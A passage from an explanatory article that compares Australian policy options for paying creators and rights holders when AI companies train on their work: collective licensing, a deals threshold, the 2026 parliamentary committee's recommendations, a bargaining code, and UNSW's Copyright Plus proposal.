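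If he is right, the collective-licence option would give societies a reason to build these systems, but the deals-threshold option would give them little reason to build one for unprotected work that companies could use without paying. Under the deals-threshold option, a society might build only enough to sign one qualifying deal. Under the collective-licence option, societies would also have to advertise to non-members, trace them and handle their complaints.

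Under either option, the government would have to specify what counts as digital protection and appoint someone to investigate breaches. The deals-threshold option would also need an official who could read confidential contracts and decide whether a company had qualified. The Copyright Tribunal settles disputes about licence fees and is not set up to inspect datasets. Piper Alderman notes that the government has proposed a new AI safety regulator for frontier companies. The government could give it the job, but the regulator would need different staff to check whether someone had paid for a photograph than to check whether a model is dangerous.

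A government-run fund would add politics to the administrative work. The Strategist lists as an advantage of its permit-and-fund plan the government's ability to adjust the permit or the fund as technology changes. For creators, this flexibility is also the main risk. In his column for Dubbo Photo News, Sims predicts that the payments will be "miserly" and their allocation opaque and "ripe for politicking".

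### The parliamentary committee's recommendations

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, on 24 November 2026. Recommendations 31 to 38 deal with copyright and training data. The committee did not choose between the two options, but its recommendations would reassign several of the jobs in the table.

The committee strongly recommended a mechanism to make it easier and fairer for rights holders and creators to be paid when companies train large language models on their work in Australia. Including creators matters for people such as a singer who has signed away the rights to a recording. The committee also wanted reform to address the needs of small rights holders and individual creators as well as large owners. It remains unresolved how the money would reach the person who made the work when a label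 or publisher holds the rights.

The recommendation's wording, as Piper Alderman summarises it, has two other gaps. It refers to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, so read literally it would not cover the photographer's pictures in an image generator or the label's recordings in a music generator. The committee may have been using the term loosely for all generative AI. The recommendation also covers only training in Australia, so a company could avoid the payment by training overseas.

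Recommendation 37 would make companies accountable for their training data. If they had to publish a detailed list, rights holders could search it for their work in minutes. If they only had to keep records that an auditor could read, rights holders would depend on the auditor to check. A short summary such as "licensed and publicly available text" would not show rights holders whether their work was used. The committee did not specify how detailed the information must be or how it would be accessed, so the recommendation could shift most of the detection work to AI companies or hardly any of it.

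The proposed penalties for breaching technical protections would not cover unprotected copies of the photographer's work. She might benefit more from the committee's proposed duty to negotiate with identifiable rights holders, if a name under a picture made her identifiable. The newspaper and the label would be identifiable under almost any version of that test.

The committee wrote that AI companies "must pay for that Australian content first", yet it also wanted them to have enough certainty to train in the country. These aims are compatible when the content has a known owner, such as a newspaper publisher. If the owner is unknown, a company could pay first only through a collecting society or fund, as under the collective-licence option.

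APRA AMCOS welcomed the finding that creators must keep control. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, it argues that licences would give the companies that certainty. Licensing works for every song APRA AMCOS can license, but not for the recipe blogger or forum contributor whom no collecting society represents.

In his dissent, Pocock proposed a three-year freeze on copyright changes, which would keep the arrangements in the table's present-law column. Rights holders would not have to mark anything, but they would still have to prove what a company had copied, unless the authorities proved it for them.

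### Making companies negotiate

Sims wants the government to urge or, preferably, require AI companies to negotiate with those "whose content they clearly need". If that proves too difficult, he would let voluntary deals and the courts determine access to content. Under either plan, rights holders would not have to learn about or use an opt-out.

His model is presumably the 2021 News Media Bargaining Code, which he spearheaded when he ran the ACCC. According to Australasian Lawyer, the code forced Google and Meta to pay $1 billion to Australian media companies. It lets the Treasurer designate a digital platform, which must then bargain with eligible news businesses. If they can't agree on payment, each side makes a final offer and arbitrators normally choose one of them. This discourages extreme offers, because the side that makes one is likely to lose. Google and Meta signed most of their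 deals to avoid designation.

Morgan also suggests mediation or arbitration where the two sides can't agree. This would be much better for a regional newspaper than the deals-threshold option, because the AI company could not simply choose a cheaper publisher, and an arbitrator would limit the advantage of the company's size.

The plan is weaker for everyone else. An AI company will deny that it "clearly needs" any particular work, and it will usually be right. Parliament could replace that test with a list of eligible businesses, as the news code does, but the code requires more than $150,000 in annual revenue, which would exclude many freelancers. The photographer would keep her present right to refuse, which is more than the deals-threshold option offers her, but she would probably not get to negotiate or be paid.

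Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its Australian news deals, and an AI company that disliked a bargaining code could likewise withdraw and train in the United States. Sims's requirement would be more effective if it applied to any company selling AI services to Australians, wherever it trained its models. That would be a bigger intervention than either of the leaked options, and American technology companies would probably ask their government to oppose it.

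One advantage of his fallback, leaving the law alone, is that nobody needs to build anything. It also has some official support. Morgan points out that the Productivity Commission, whose interim report started the dispute, later concluded that it was premature to change copyright law. But litigation mostly helps owners who can afford it. The label can take an AI company to court, and a group of newspapers perhaps could, but the photographer would have to hope that their cases set a useful precedent.

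### Copyright Plus

Sims and the two leaked options all deal mainly with copyright owners. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) published a different proposal on 28 October. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) describes it as a framework to help Australian creators "without turning back the clock on AI". Kathy Bowrey, a law professor at UNSW, explains the reasoning in Pearls and Irritations' *Artists need copyright plus in the age of AI*.

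Bowrey first distinguishes copyright owners from artists. Copyright often belongs to a company, and the words "creator" and "creative" do not appear in the Copyright Act. Early gramophone companies recorded music without paying composers, because the law did not then treat a recording as a copy. Later they wanted their own copyright to stop rivals from copying their records. They won it in Britain partly by pointing to the high fees they paid stars such as the Australian soprano Nellie Melba, though most artists never got terms like hers.

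She thinks AI licensing is repeating this. Owners with large catalogues will always make a deal, and are already doing so. In May, Universal and Spotify announced a licence for AI-generated covers and remixes by fans. American lawyers report that artists are also being asked to sign over rights in their image, voice and likeness, and similar clauses are appearing in Australian authors' contracts. Australia has no comparable law protecting a person's voice or likeness, so a company may not even need the artist's agreement. Bowrey also doesn't expect licensed remixes to infringe an artist's moral rights, which are the rights to be named as the author and to object to harmful treatment of a work.

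She concludes from this that copyright owners are owed a licence, but that artists need further protection, possibly in a different law. AI companies would still need the owner's permission, and the "plus" would protect artists whether or not they owned the copyright. The singer in the label example would benefit most. The photographer, who already owns most of her pictures, would gain little, and the newspaper would gain nothing obvious.

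Bowrey's essay makes a good case that a licence can leave artists out, but it does not specify the new rights or who would pay for them. If artists could sign the rights away, labels and publishers would add a clause to their contracts requiring it. If they could not sign them away, an AI company that had licensed a recording might also need agreement from the singer, the guitarist and the drummer, which would add to the number of small rights holders it has to deal with. A right over voice and likeness would apply mostly to what a model produces, so it would do little for a session musician whose playing helped to train a model but whom no listener could recognise.

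A right to payment would avoid some of these problems because nobody would need the artist's permission. MEAA, the union for performers and journalists, proposes one in *Media and creative workers call for new laws to enforce remuneration rights*. Under its plan for "equitable remuneration", original creators would be paid whenever someone broadcast their work or communicated it to the public, and they could not sign away that right. The union wants to extend it to AI. Parliament would have to include training expressly in the law, since copying a song into a private dataset is not a broadcast.

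The union says the right, together with measures such as licensing and tracking, could raise creators' incomes by tens of thousands of dollars a year. Paying 50,000 creators $20,000 each would cost $1 billion a year. That is as much as the news code reportedly raised in total, so broadcasters and streaming services would probably have to pay a large part of it.
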